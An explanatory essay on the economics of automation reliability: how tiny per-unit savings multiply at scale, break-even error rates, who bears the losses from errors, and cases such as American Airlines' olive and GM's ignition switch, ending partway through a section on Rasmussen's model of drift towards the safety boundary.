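# Small savings at large scale and the reliability of automated systems

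## How does a small saving become a large one, and what does "good enough" mean?

Airlines, call centres, social media platforms and the companies that run language models (the programs behind chatbots) repeat a few tasks an enormous number of times. A cheaper way of doing one of these tasks may save a cent or less each time but add up to millions of dollars a year. It may also fail slightly more often, or remove a protection that isn't needed on most days, and repetition multiplies those losses too. Any organisation that automates such a task has to decide how reliable the system must be, how much spare capacity to keep in case it fails, and how much to spend on checking its work.

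### The olive

The usual example of a small saving becoming a large one comes from American Airlines. Business writers say that Robert Crandall, who ran the airline from the mid-1980s until 1998, removed one olive from every salad it served, which saved $40,000 a year without any passenger noticing.

Only part of this story is well documented. In Blumenthal (1986), a New York Times article on the effects of deregulation on air travel, the olive story comes from a different executive, Thomas Plaskett, American's senior vice president for marketing. He said the airline had recently calculated that it could save $100,000 a year by leaving one olive out of each salad. A spokesman could not immediately say whether the olives had been removed. This is good evidence that someone at American did the calculation. There is much weaker evidence that anyone acted on it, that the idea was Crandall's,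 or that the saving came to $40,000.

The details changed as people retold the story. Gary Leff's *A Lesson About Cost Controls That Airline Executives Need To Learn*, on the blog View from the Wing, gives the saving as $40,000 and limits the olive story to first class. Mashed's *How Serving One Less Olive Per Salad Saved American Airlines $100,000* traces the $100,000 figure to a 2001 ABC report and the $40,000 figure to Forbes, among others. In the Straight Dope message board thread *Refute my sisters email*, a reader who searched the web for the claim reported that about half the results put the saving at $440,000. The two main figures may not conflict. At a cent an olive, $100,000 is ten million salads and $40,000 is four million. The larger number could cover the whole aircraft and the smaller only first class, though that is guesswork.

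When Continental Airlines stopped giving out free pretzels and cookies in 2011, it saved about ten cents per customer on tickets that averaged more than $340. The airline put the total saving at roughly $2.5 million a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airline pretzels no longer free on Continental*. At ten cents each, that is about 25 million customers a year.

Such savings may be too small to matter to a large airline. United Airlines told its flight attendants that dropping cocktail picks would save $80,000 a year. One Mile at a Time's *United Airlines Cuts Cocktail Picks, Saves $80K/Year* objected that this was nothing beside annual revenue of more than $43 billion, or about two dollars in every million. Plaskett's own airline, American, had saved far more by fitting more passengers into each plane. By his account, its Boeing 727-200s carried 122 passengers before deregulation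 and 150 by 1986.

Leff defends the olive decision by arguing that the habit matters more than the item, since savings of $40,000 add up once every employee is making decisions of that kind. He also explains that most small costs remain because a senior manager's time is worth more than any one of them, so nobody looks. This seems right, and scale matters because deciding about the olive takes the same hour of somebody's attention whether the airline serves a thousand salads or ten million, but the saving is worth more than that hour only at ten million.

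### The guard dog

Crandall told the other story himself in *The Man Who Fired a Dog To Save a Buck*, an interview with Time in the autumn of 1991. American had a man guarding a cargo warehouse in the Caribbean all night. While going through the budget, Crandall asked to cut the cost, and his staff replied that they needed the guard to prevent thefts. He had them make the guard part-time and rotate his nights so that nobody would know when he would be there. The next year he replaced the guard with a dog. The year after that he asked for another cut, and when his staff said they were already down to a dog, he suggested playing a recording of its snarl instead. He told the magazine that this worked.

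The warehouse story is first-hand, unlike the olive story, but Crandall liked telling it. In December of the same year, the Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* gave a shorter version with no part-time guard, in which the dog lasted only a few months. In Leff's version, a sign about a guard dog replaced the watchman, and Leff remarks that Crandall's stories sometimes seem apocryphal. It is probably safest to treat the story as an illustration Crandall chose, and to ask whether it illustrates what he thought it did.

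He told both kinds of story to make the same point about thrift, and the olive and the guard look alike on a budget sheet. They differ in how anyone would find out that the cut had been a mistake. Passengers who miss an olive can say so the same day, and an airline can learn most of what it needs by looking at the trays that come back. FlyerTalk's *How a $40k Olive Might Have Changed Air Travel* quotes a retelling by the travel columnist Michael Gebicki, who wrote that American had concluded that three-quarters of its passengers left the olive uneaten, and also that it had not lost a single customer over the change. An airline could count leftover olives in an afternoon, but it could hardly establish that no customer had left because of the change. Neither detail appears in what Plaskett told Blumenthal.

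Crandall's evidence that the recording worked was that nobody could be sure whether there was a dog inside. Even a few years without a theft would have proved little about whether the cut was wise, because a guard is useful only when a thief comes. Suppose, for illustration, that the watchman cost $15,000 a year, and that removing him added a one-in-ten chance each year of a theft costing $200,000. The added risk would cost $20,000 a year on average, so the cut would lose $5,000 a year. But the chance of getting through three years without such a theft is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so nearly three in four managers who made this bad decision could report after three years that it had worked.

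The cuts also came one at a time. In Crandall's telling, each proposal started from whatever protection the last one had left, and nobody compared a tape recorder with a full-time watchman. A reader commenting under Leff's post described the same pattern in a story from the car trade: one manager lets a pound of air out of a full tyre without trouble, several more do the same, and the tyre ends up five pounds low. Another commenter, who wrote as one of Crandall's former field managers, replied in effect that American measured its service closely enough to catch any such slide. That may be true of service, because customers complain about it and managers can measure the complaints.

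### The terms, in one example

An automated reply to a customer query has some features of both the olive and guard examples, and it is simple enough to use for explaining the terms. The figures below are also invented.

An online shop receives 50 million routine queries a year, most of them about where a parcel is or how to return it. An employee on $18 an hour reads each query and picks a reply from a menu, which takes ten seconds and costs 5 cents in wages. A program can pick the reply for 1 cent. One answered query is a *unit*. The *per-unit saving* (s) is 4 cents and the *volume* (N) is 50 million a year, so the program saves $2 million a year before the cost of building, testing and maintaining it. That cost is $500,000 a year, which leaves the shop with $1.5 million. It is a *fixed cost* (F) because it does not grow with volume. A rival with a tenth of the queries would save only $200,000,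 which is less than the fixed cost, so it would do better to keep its staff.

Both the staff and the program sometimes pick the wrong reply. The *error rate* (p) is the share of units handled wrongly. In this example, the staff's rate (p_h) is 1 per cent, and the machine's rate is p_m. Most wrong replies waste a few minutes of a customer's time and require a second message from the shop. A few do much more harm, as when a customer relies on the wrong return deadline and can no longer return an expensive coat. The *price of error* (L) is the average loss per wrong reply, whoever bears it. Here it is $10. The shop bears 40 per cent of this, or $4, through refunds, repeat queries and customers who do not come back, and customers bear the other $6.

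Two further expenses do not show up in the replies. One is a *safety margin*, which is capacity, time, staff or redundancy beyond what normal operation needs. If the shop keeps ten of its former staff at $36,000 a year each so that somebody can answer when the program breaks down, it pays $360,000 a year and sees no visible benefit in a year without a breakdown. The warehouse guard was an expense of this kind.

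*Verification* is any work done to find out whether outputs are right, before or after they take effect. Checking a reply against the customer's order might take 30 seconds and cost 15 cents, nearly four times what the program saves on that reply. Checking all 50 million replies would cost $7.5 million. Checking one in a hundred would cost $75,000 and give a good estimate of the program's error rate, but 99 per cent of the wrong replies would still go out uncorrected.

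### Three meanings of "good enough"

Suppose somebody at the shop says that the program is good enough to use. They could mean that it is *as reliable as before*, with an error rate no higher than the staff's. They could mean that it is *worthwhile for the firm*, because the shop saves more than it loses through any extra errors. Or they could mean that it is *worthwhile for everyone*, because the saving exceeds the total extra loss, including customers' losses. A program may meet some of these standards but not others, depending only on its error rate. The table leaves out spending on safety margins and verification.

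| Machine error rate | Change in wrong replies per year | Shop's net gain | Net gain counting everyone | Good enough in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 50,000 fewer | $1.7 million | $2.0 million | All three |
| 1.2% | 100,000 more | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | Worthwhile for the firm and for everyone |
| 1.4% | 200,000 more | $0.7 million | −$0.5 million | Worthwhile for the firm only |
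| 1.8% | 400,000 more | −$0.1 million | −$2.5 million | None |

In the 1.4 per cent row, 200,000 extra wrong replies at $10 each do $2 million of damage. The shop bears $800,000 of that, which leaves it $700,000 of its $1.5 million saving. Customers bear the other $1.2 million and get nothing in exchange unless the shop lowers its prices.

Requiring a machine to be as reliable as before is an appealing but crude rule. It needs no estimate of what an error costs, and if the machine passes, the number of mistakes does not rise. But it would exclude the program in the 1.2 per cent row, which leaves the shop and its customers together half a million dollars better off. It also treats the old error rate as a sensible standard, when that rate may be poor or may never have been measured. Finally, equal error rates can hide unequal harm. Staff who muddle up parcel dates and a program that misstates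 return deadlines may both be wrong one time in a hundred, while the program's mistakes cost far more.

A manager with a budget tends to ask whether the program is worthwhile for the firm, which depends on who pays for mistakes. If the shop had borne the full $10, it would have rejected the program at 1.4 per cent. The break-even error rate, at which extra errors exactly use up the saving, therefore depends on whose losses are counted.

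Economists usually judge whether a change is worth making by counting everyone's losses. This standard is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to put a price on harm that the firm never sees. A change can also meet it and still leave some people worse off. In the 1.2 per cent row, the shop gains $1.1 million and its customers lose $600,000. Someone who thinks people should not bear extra risk for another party's saving could accept every number in the table and still object.

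The choice of standard hardly matters for the olive. A passenger who was going to leave it on the plate loses almost nothing without it, so the cut is worthwhile for the airline and for everyone. The warehouse case is less clear. Most cargo in an airline's shed belongs to somebody else, and a theft may cost the owner or an insurer more than it costs the airline, so a recording of a dog could be worthwhile for American but not overall.

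The example suggests that scale can push organisations towards different standards. Suppose the shop's volume doubles to 100 million queries while the program still errs 1.8 per cent of the time. The fixed cost stays at $500,000, so the shop's loss of $0.1 million becomes a gain of $0.3 million. A program that met none of the standards is now worthwhile for the firm, even though the loss counting everyone grows from $2.5 million to $4.5 million. But checking a sample of 500,000 replies still costs $75,000, half as much per query as before, and any resulting improvement can now make twice as much money.

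## Does a larger scale lower the reliability that a firm should require?

When the online shop doubled its volume, a program that had been too unreliable became worthwhile, but only because customers bore most of the damage. A shop that bore every loss itself would have rejected the program at any volume, because the extra errors cost 8 cents a query and the program saved only 4. To isolate the effect of scale, we start with a firm that bears all the losses from its mistakes and later consider one that can pass some of them on.

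### The break-even error rate

Switching one unit from a person to a machine saves s. It also changes the chance of an error from p_h to p_m, which costs the firm (p_m − p_h) × L on average. Over N units the firm gains N times the difference, and it has to pay the fixed cost F out of that gain. So it should automate if

N × [s − (p_m − p_h) × L] > F

Dividing both sides by N and solving for the machine's error rate gives

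p_m < p_h + (s − F/N) / L

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Volume affects it only through F/N, the fixed cost per unit. As volume grows, F/N shrinks towards zero and the break-even rate rises towards p_h + s/L, but never exceeds that limit.

Suppose a person handles a unit for $5 and a machine does it for 50 cents, saving $4.50 a unit. Each error costs $50, people get 4 per cent of units wrong, and the machine's fixed cost is $2 million a year.

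| Units per year | Fixed cost per unit | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $6.67 | None: even a faultless machine loses money |
| 400,000 | $5.00 | 3% |
| 500,000 | $4.00 | 5% |
| 5 million | $0.40 | 12.2% |
| 50 million | $0.04 | 12.9% |
| 5 billion | $0.0004 | Just under 13% |

A larger scale therefore lowers the reliability that this firm should require, but almost all of the change happens at smaller scales. Going from 500,000 units to 5 million adds about seven percentage points to the error rate the firm can tolerate, while going from 50 million to 5 billion adds less than a tenth of a point. A firm with 400,000 units needs a machine that errs less often than its staff, but a firm with 50 million can accept one that errs three times as often as its staff.

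When the error rate is above the ceiling, a larger volume increases the loss. A machine that errs 14 per cent of the time loses the firm 50 cents per unit before the fixed cost. That is $25 million a year at 50 million units and $2.5 billion at 5 billion units.

The size of the total saving is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm can let the error rate rise. Suppose a system is used 10 billion times a year, a cheaper method saves a tenth of a cent per use, and each error costs $1. The method saves $10 million a year, but s/L is only 0.001, so even with no fixed cost the firm can accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage point in the error rate. At this volume, that rise means 10 million more errors a year, which use up the whole $10 million. If the error rate rose by half a percentage point, the extra errors would cost $50 million a year, five times the saving.

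The ceiling on the increase in error rate depends on the saving per unit relative to the cost of one error, L, regardless of volume. The $4.50 saving against a $50 error allows the error rate to rise by nine percentage points, and the saving of a tenth of a cent against a $1 error allows a rise of 0.1 points. L therefore needs the most careful estimate, and it is usually the hardest number to measure, including for language models. If errors in the second example cost $2, the allowed increase halves to 0.05 points.

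### When nobody does the work now, or the machine does it better

The formula compares the machine with a person who already does the job, but often nobody does. A firm might leave messages unanswered at night, or never inspect a cheap part, because staff would cost more than the work is worth. Then p_h drops out of the formula. If handling a unit is worth v to the firm and the machine costs c per unit to run, the firm should use the machine when its error rate is below (v − c − F/N) / L.

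People often defend such a system as better than nothing, but this test can be stricter than the comparison with staff. In the running example, a person costs $5 and makes errors that cost $2 a unit on average, so a firm that chooses to employ people must value the work at $7 or more. Suppose that another firm values the same work at only $3 and has therefore never staffed it. With the same machine and the same $50 errors, it can accept an error rate of at most $2.50/$50, or 5 per cent, while the firm with staff could accept nearly 13 per cent. The second firm's limit is lower because smaller losses are enough to cancel the value of the work. The test becomes lenient when the work is valuable and no one is available to do it. If a unit of such work is worth $20, the firm can gain from a machine that is wrong more than a third of the time.

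When a machine costs less to run than people and also makes fewer errors, both savings grow with scale, and the firm faces no trade-off between cost and reliability. At a 2 per cent error rate, the machine in the running example saves $4.50 a unit in running costs and another $1 in avoided errors. It pays for itself at about 364,000 units, compared with 444,000 for a machine that is only as accurate as people. The firm might even pay more for the machine than for a person. At a 1 per cent error rate, it could spend up to $6.50 a unit and still come out ahead, ignoring fixed costs.

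### How much volume does automation need?

Volume matters only through the fixed cost, so its effect depends on how large fixed costs are compared with the work that one firm has to automate. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, tried to make this comparison for computer vision, the software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that this software might take over, such as checking products for defects. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate the work had to be, then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years.

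Svanberg and colleagues call the volume at which the machine and the person cost the same the *minimum viable scale*. With equal error rates, it is F/s in the notation above. They give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000, who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that a typical system costs $1,765,000 up front to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain, so maintenance alone would cost the bakery about 17 times what it saved.

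Most firms were in the bakery's position. Only 23 per cent of the pay for vision tasks went to work that a firm would find worth automating if it built its own system. A company with 5,000 employees could justify automating less than a tenth of its vision work. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, even a firm with more than a million workers could not justify automating the last 15 per cent. If a single system could do each task for the whole American economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23 per cent to 88 per cent.

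Making the system better or cheaper had much less effect. A system worth twice as much as the worker raised the share only from 23 per cent to 30. Free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team raised it to 49 per cent. The work is spread across so many small employers that even a modest fixed cost rules out automating much of it.

These estimates are now out of date. Svanberg and colleagues took engineering costs from one earlier project, used wages from 2022, and assumed that someone must adapt a model to each task. They recognised that better general-purpose models would reduce the cost of adaptation, but doubted that such models would entirely replace specialised ones.

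In a newer estimate, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. At the scale of a single firm, 10.8 per cent of vision-task pay was worth automating, and only 2.4 per cent was worth automating fully. The total rose to 96.7 per cent when all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared a system, and to 99.6 per cent when the whole economy did. This is a better model of the decision, but Li and colleagues took their engineering, data and computing costs from the 2024 study.

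The shared figures are probably more relevant today. In a 2026 survey of senior executives, Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms using AI rent it from outside providers, according to a summary published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. A firm that rents pays a small part of the development cost, though it still has to fit the system into its own work. Renting therefore brings a small firm's F/N, and its tolerance for errors, closer to a large firm's.

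Neither study shows firms accepting more errors as they grow, because both assume human-level accuracy. Svanberg and colleagues excluded less accurate machines, arguing that an employer would fire a person who made that many mistakes. This argument seems to overlook price. An employer fires an inaccurate worker because a better one costs about the same, but a machine at a tenth of the price may be worth keeping at twice the error rate.

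### Scale also pays for accuracy

The break-even rate is the worst performance a firm should accept. It may do better to buy a more accurate machine, and this is where scale pushes the other way. Li and colleagues find that good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. In the cost formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, the data needed grows so steeply that halving a system's error rate takes roughly 320 times as many training examples. (Their underlying measurements stop at 95 per cent accuracy, so the cost of going further is an extrapolation.)

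Most of this is a fixed cost, because a firm pays for the examples once, however many units it handles afterwards. Suppose the $2 million machine in the running example errs 8 per cent of the time, and that another $20 million a year would cut its error rate to 4 per cent. The improvement is worth $2 a unit, so it pays for itself above 10 million units a year.

| Units per year | Best choice | Error rate |
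|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Keep the staff | 4% |
| 5 million | The $2 million machine | 8% |
| 50 million | The improved machine | 4% |

On these invented figures, the medium-sized firm has the worst service because it can afford the machine but not a good one. The largest firm could tolerate the most errors, but it removes them because doing so earns it an extra $80 million a year. Li and colleagues report a similar effect in their model, where sharing a system more widely shifts the cheapest choice towards higher-quality models and more automation. The prediction depends on firms being able to buy accuracy with a one-off expense. If each unit needs a more expensive model or a person to check it, the cost grows with volume and this advantage of scale disappears.

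### So-so automation

Under the rule, a firm should automate whenever the gain is above zero, however small. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) coined the term *so-so technologies* in *Automation and New Tasks* for machines that replace workers but save very little. The standard example is supermarket self-checkout, which Acemoglu called "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device" (quoted in MIT News, *Study*).

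The running example shows how this can happen at 50 million units a year. At $5 each, the firm pays its staff $250 million for the work, which employs 5,000 people at $50,000. Any of these machines would replace all of them:

| Machine | Running cost per unit | Error rate | Firm's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and accurate | $0.50 | 4% | $223 million |
| Accurate but barely cheaper than a person | $4.95 | 4% | $0.5 million |
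| Cheap but error-prone | $0.50 | 12.9% | $0.5 million |

The error-prone machine costs a tenth as much as a person, but it is as so-so as the machine that saves 5 cents, because the cost of its 4.45 million extra errors a year cancels almost all of its savings. Any machine whose error rate is close to break-even is so-so in this sense, however cheap it is.

Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, explains why this matters for the whole economy. The productivity gain is roughly labour's share of costs, times the share of labour's tasks that machines take over, times the proportional saving on each of those tasks. If labour is 60 per cent of costs and machines take over a tenth of its tasks, a 30 per cent saving raises productivity by 1.8 per cent. A 1 per cent saving raises it by only 0.06 per cent, although the same number of people lose their tasks. In Restrepo's model, large savings make the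 economy grow enough to raise everyone's wages. Displaced workers have lower real wages only if the savings are small and they cannot easily move to other work, but improving a machine that a firm already uses displaces nobody.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a simulated labour market. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when an AI worker cost 70 per cent of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the full wage. When AI was cheap, firms expanded and hired people too. When it was expensive, they stayed small and still filled many of their openings with AI. Much of this result depends on the assumption that AI workers apply to five firms in the time a person applies to about one, so it is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

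A firm's saving can also be larger than the gain to the economy as a whole. Suppose the person paid $5 a unit could earn only $4 elsewhere, and a machine does the work for $4.50. The firm saves 50 cents a unit, but the economy loses 50 cents because it spends $4.50 to free labour worth $4. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms target automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. According to MIT Economics' *Study*, they estimate that this targeting cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains in the United States between 1980 and 2016.

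Economists dispute how much of this happens. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation, though Acemoglu calls the findings controversial. Boston Review's *Technology is unlikely to create shared prosperity* questions whether automation caused the decline in shared prosperity at all. Economists also disagree about whether the idea fits AI. In June 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he still expected AI to add only about 0.55 per cent to productivity over ten years. By then Imas had concluded, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that the latest revised national figures were showing signs of gains from AI. If the total gains are large, many uses of AI could still be so-so, but they would make up a smaller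 part of its overall effect.

Another objection is that so-so machines improve. Acemoglu concedes this in Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, where he expects self-checkout to become efficient within 10 or 15 years. He adds that some firms knowingly accept a poor return now to gather data and learn. Such a machine may be a good investment over its whole life, though that does little to help the people it replaced at the start.

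Gans raises the objection most relevant to scale in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*. He argues that firms adopt AI only where the gain is significant, because adoption is hard and forces them to reorganise. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, offers some support for this. It concludes that low wages hold automation back because the small gains do not cover the initial costs and risks.

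But this hurdle is at least partly a fixed cost, which is easier to recover as volume grows. If a firm must recover $2 million a year, a machine that saves it a net 5 cents a unit is not worth installing below 40 million units a year. A firm that handles 5 million units would need a net saving of more than 40 cents a unit. So Gans is probably right about most small and medium-sized firms that build their own systems. His argument is weaker for very large firms, and for small firms that rent a system someone else has paid to build, unless the cost of reorganising grows with the amount of work.

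## Why would a firm accept more errors than is worthwhile for everyone affected?

So far we have assumed that the firm replacing a $5 worker with a 50-cent machine pays for all of its own mistakes, but few firms do. The *share of loss borne* (φ) is the fraction of the price of error (L) that falls on the organisation that chose the system. For the online shop it was 40 per cent. A firm that considers only its own finances uses φL instead of L.

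### Other people bear the losses

If the firm bears a share φ of each loss, the highest error rate it can tolerate at large volumes is p_h + s/(φL). In the running example, a firm that bears every loss has a ceiling of 13 per cent. If it bears a quarter, a $50 error costs it only $12.50 and the ceiling rises to 40 per cent. If it bears a tenth, the ceiling is 94 per cent, so the firm can tolerate almost any machine.

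Suppose the firm bears a quarter of the losses from its errors, handles 50 million units a year and installs a machine that errs 20 per cent of the time. The machine saves the firm $4.50 a unit but adds $8 a unit in losses, of which the firm pays $2. After the machine's $2 million fixed cost, the firm gains $123 million a year and everyone else loses $300 million.

Negligence law is supposed to close this gap. The usual statement of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL. L is the whole loss, whoever suffers it, so a court that applies the Hand formula, as it is now called, asks whether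 a precaution is worthwhile for everyone. A firm that skips such a precaution must pay for the resulting harm, which raises its φ towards 1.

Legal liability discourages errors only if victims sue. Somebody who loses $6 because of a wrong reply about a parcel will not hire a lawyer, and may never learn that the reply was wrong. Liability is therefore least effective when errors are small and scattered, as they usually are when a system handles millions of cheap transactions.

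Liability also works only if the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms and people who cannot. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they have nothing more to lose. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

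In Shavell's model, as in the Hand formula, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. Suppose that a $2,700 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The precaution is worthwhile, because it prevents $8,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, but a firm with $30,000 can't pay more than that. The precaution would save it only $2,400 in expected payments, so it won't take it. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so the same firm would take the precaution to avoid the full $3,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. A firm with $20,000 would be careless under either rule.

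Shavell concluded that the problem is milder under negligence, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that this ranking reverses when care costs money instead of effort. Insurance does not solve the problem by itself, because the firm may decide not to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to its victims.

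Large firms have more assets, so by this reasoning they should be more careful. The exceptions are when the harm could be as large as the firm's total assets, and when a large firm has placed a risky operation in a small subsidiary.

A more general objection to the whole argument is that prices can make a firm bear its customers' losses. The online shop's customers bear $6 of the cost of each wrong reply, so a rise in the error rate from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent costs them 2.4 cents a query. If they knew this and could easily go elsewhere, the shop would have to cut its prices by 2.4 cents a query to keep them, and would then bear the whole loss without a court's involvement. The objection holds for customers who know the error rate, but not for those who don't or for people who never dealt with the firm, such as a driver who hits somebody else's stalled car.

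### Savings arrive now and losses arrive later

A cheaper part lowers costs in the quarter the firm starts using it. The harm may take years to appear, and by then the manager who made the saving has often moved on. The harm may also be spread over so many people that no one connects the cases.

General Motors' ignition switch is a well-documented example. GM put it into production in 2002 although it turned more easily than the company's own specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

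GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the affair, writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that engineers offered one committee two "Best Solutions" in March 2005, neither of which improved the switch itself. GM closed the inquiry because no solution represented an "acceptable business case", a phrase that appears in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014). Dealers received a notice suggesting that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

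In the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), Congresswoman Diana DeGette cited a repair cost of 57 cents from a GM document. An internal email in AllAboutLean's *Excerpt from GM Email on the GM Recalls* (2014) put the extra cost at about 90 cents a switch, with 10 to 15 cents of that recovered through fewer warranty claims, plus $400,000 for tooling. A Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News supports the 90 cents and the tooling cost, but the warranty figure comes only from the blog's transcription.

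The email mentions a volume of almost 500,000. For that many switches, the change would have cost about $850,000 and saved $50,000 to $75,000 in warranty claims. If warranty claims had been the only losses, GM would have been right to refuse the change.

They were a tiny part of the losses. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014. CNNMoney (2015) reported that GM's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch and paid out $594.5 million. GM also forfeited $900 million under an agreement described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. According to Fortune (2016), GM had paid roughly $2 billion in penalties and settlements by September 2016. That is about $770 for every car it recalled. Even the repair had become far more expensive. GM's estimate in the U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007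 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014) was $41.3 million for 778,563 cars, or $53 each.

Ordinary discounting of future losses cannot explain the decision. The fund's payments alone come to $229 a car, which is worth about $106 at the start when discounted at 8 per cent over ten years. A 90-cent repair would therefore have been worth making if GM had put the chance of such losses at even 1 in 118. Nobody at GM had such a figure in 2005, but the warranty comparison did not include losses of this kind at all.

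The evidence was thin as well as slow to arrive. GM received more than 130 warranty claims about the problem over a decade. The federal safety regulator received more than 260 complaints about cars switching off while moving, or roughly one for every 10,000 cars that GM later recalled. In 2007 its staff considered a formal investigation of airbag failures in one model, the Chevrolet Cobalt, but decided against it because the Cobalt did not stand out from similar cars. GM's records made the pattern harder to see, because the engineer responsible for the switch had strengthened it in 2006 without changing the part number. GM's investigators then spent years wondering why newer cars with apparently identical switches had so many fewer accidents. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer found the explanation by taking two switches apart.

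GM had also gone bankrupt in the meantime, in 2009, and many of the affected customers had bought their cars before then (Insurance Journal, 2015). A victims' lawyer told Michigan Public (2014) that he feared the company would deny liability for anything before the bankruptcy. GM paid through the fund anyway, but a firm in that position might have been judgment-proof in practice.

Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that the engineers argued about cost because they had failed to see that they were dealing with a safety defect. They did not know that the airbags would fail once the key left Run. On this account, the company was not pricing its customers' lives at 90 cents each. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that the report contained no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost, according to a statement on the website of the Center for Auto Safety,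 a consumer group.

At a later hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), DeGette objected that the Valukas report never fully explained why GM had not regarded stalling as dangerous in itself. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* pointed out that more than 300 safety recalls had concerned stalling. Even the role of cost is uncertain, because the stronger switch of 2006 cost GM nothing extra and used a part available since 2001, according to Fortune (2014).

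Valukas's account of 2005 seems the more convincing one, and it makes the case a more useful example. The engineers had classed a stalling car as a nuisance, so they estimated L from warranty claims alone, and an honest calculation then showed that the repair was not worth its cost. Nobody had to weigh a death against 90 cents to reach that result. GM's conduct from the spring of 2012 was different, because by then the company knew of the danger and still took about 20 months to disclose it.

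### Customers do not pay for reliability they cannot see

A firm that bears few of the losses from its errors directly might still want to be reliable because customers will pay for reliability. How much they will pay depends on which customers the firm is worried about losing.

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) shows that when a firm that charges everyone the same price improves its quality, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to its marginal customer, the one closest to leaving. But the value to customers as a whole depends on what the improvement is worth to the average customer. If the marginal customer cares less about quality than the average customer does, the firm will provide too little of it for the number of people it serves.

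Suppose a firm makes $30 a year from each customer and could halve its errors for $2 a customer. Four-fifths of its customers would value this at $5 and the rest at $1, and the second group will leave if the price rises by more than $1. The improvement is worth $4.20 to the average customer, more than twice its cost. But if the firm makes the improvement and raises its price by $1, it earns $29 a customer. If it raises the price by $5 instead, it earns $33 from each of the four-fifths who stay, or $26.40 per original customer. Both are less than the $30 it earns by leaving the errors alone.

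The bias can also go the other way. If the wavering customers are the ones who care most about errors, perhaps because they distrust machines, the firm will provide more reliability than the average customer would want to pay for. Spence also assumes that the firm is a monopolist. With competition, a rival could charge more for a more reliable service and attract the customers who value reliability. This seems the best reply to Spence, and it is right in many markets, since people do pay more for better airlines and cars.

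A firm may accept too many errors if customers cannot tell which firm is more reliable. Suppose a customer sends the online shop ten queries a year. If 1 per cent of replies are wrong, the chance of a year without a mistake is 90 per cent, and if 1.4 per cent are wrong, it is 87 per cent. Nobody could notice that difference from personal experience. A shop that spent money to stay at 1 per cent would have higher costs than its rivals and no way to prove that it deserved a higher price. George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling.

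Scale widens the gap between what the firm knows and what its customers know. A shop with 50 million queries a year can measure its error rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point by checking a sample, while each customer still sees ten replies. Competition may make matters worse, because rivals compete on price and save money on reliability, which customers cannot see. Reviewers and consumer magazines can correct some of this by pooling many people's experience, but they are better at spotting late parcels than wrong answers that customers believed.

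### Small cuts add up

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of how this happens in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by asking for efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. These constant pressures together move the work towards the safety boundary.

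Managers and workers get quick feedback about money and effort, but they usually can't see the limit of safe operation until somebody crosses it. Several layers of protection make that limit harder to see, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. An often-cited case is the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000, which followed repeated increases in the time between maintenance checks.

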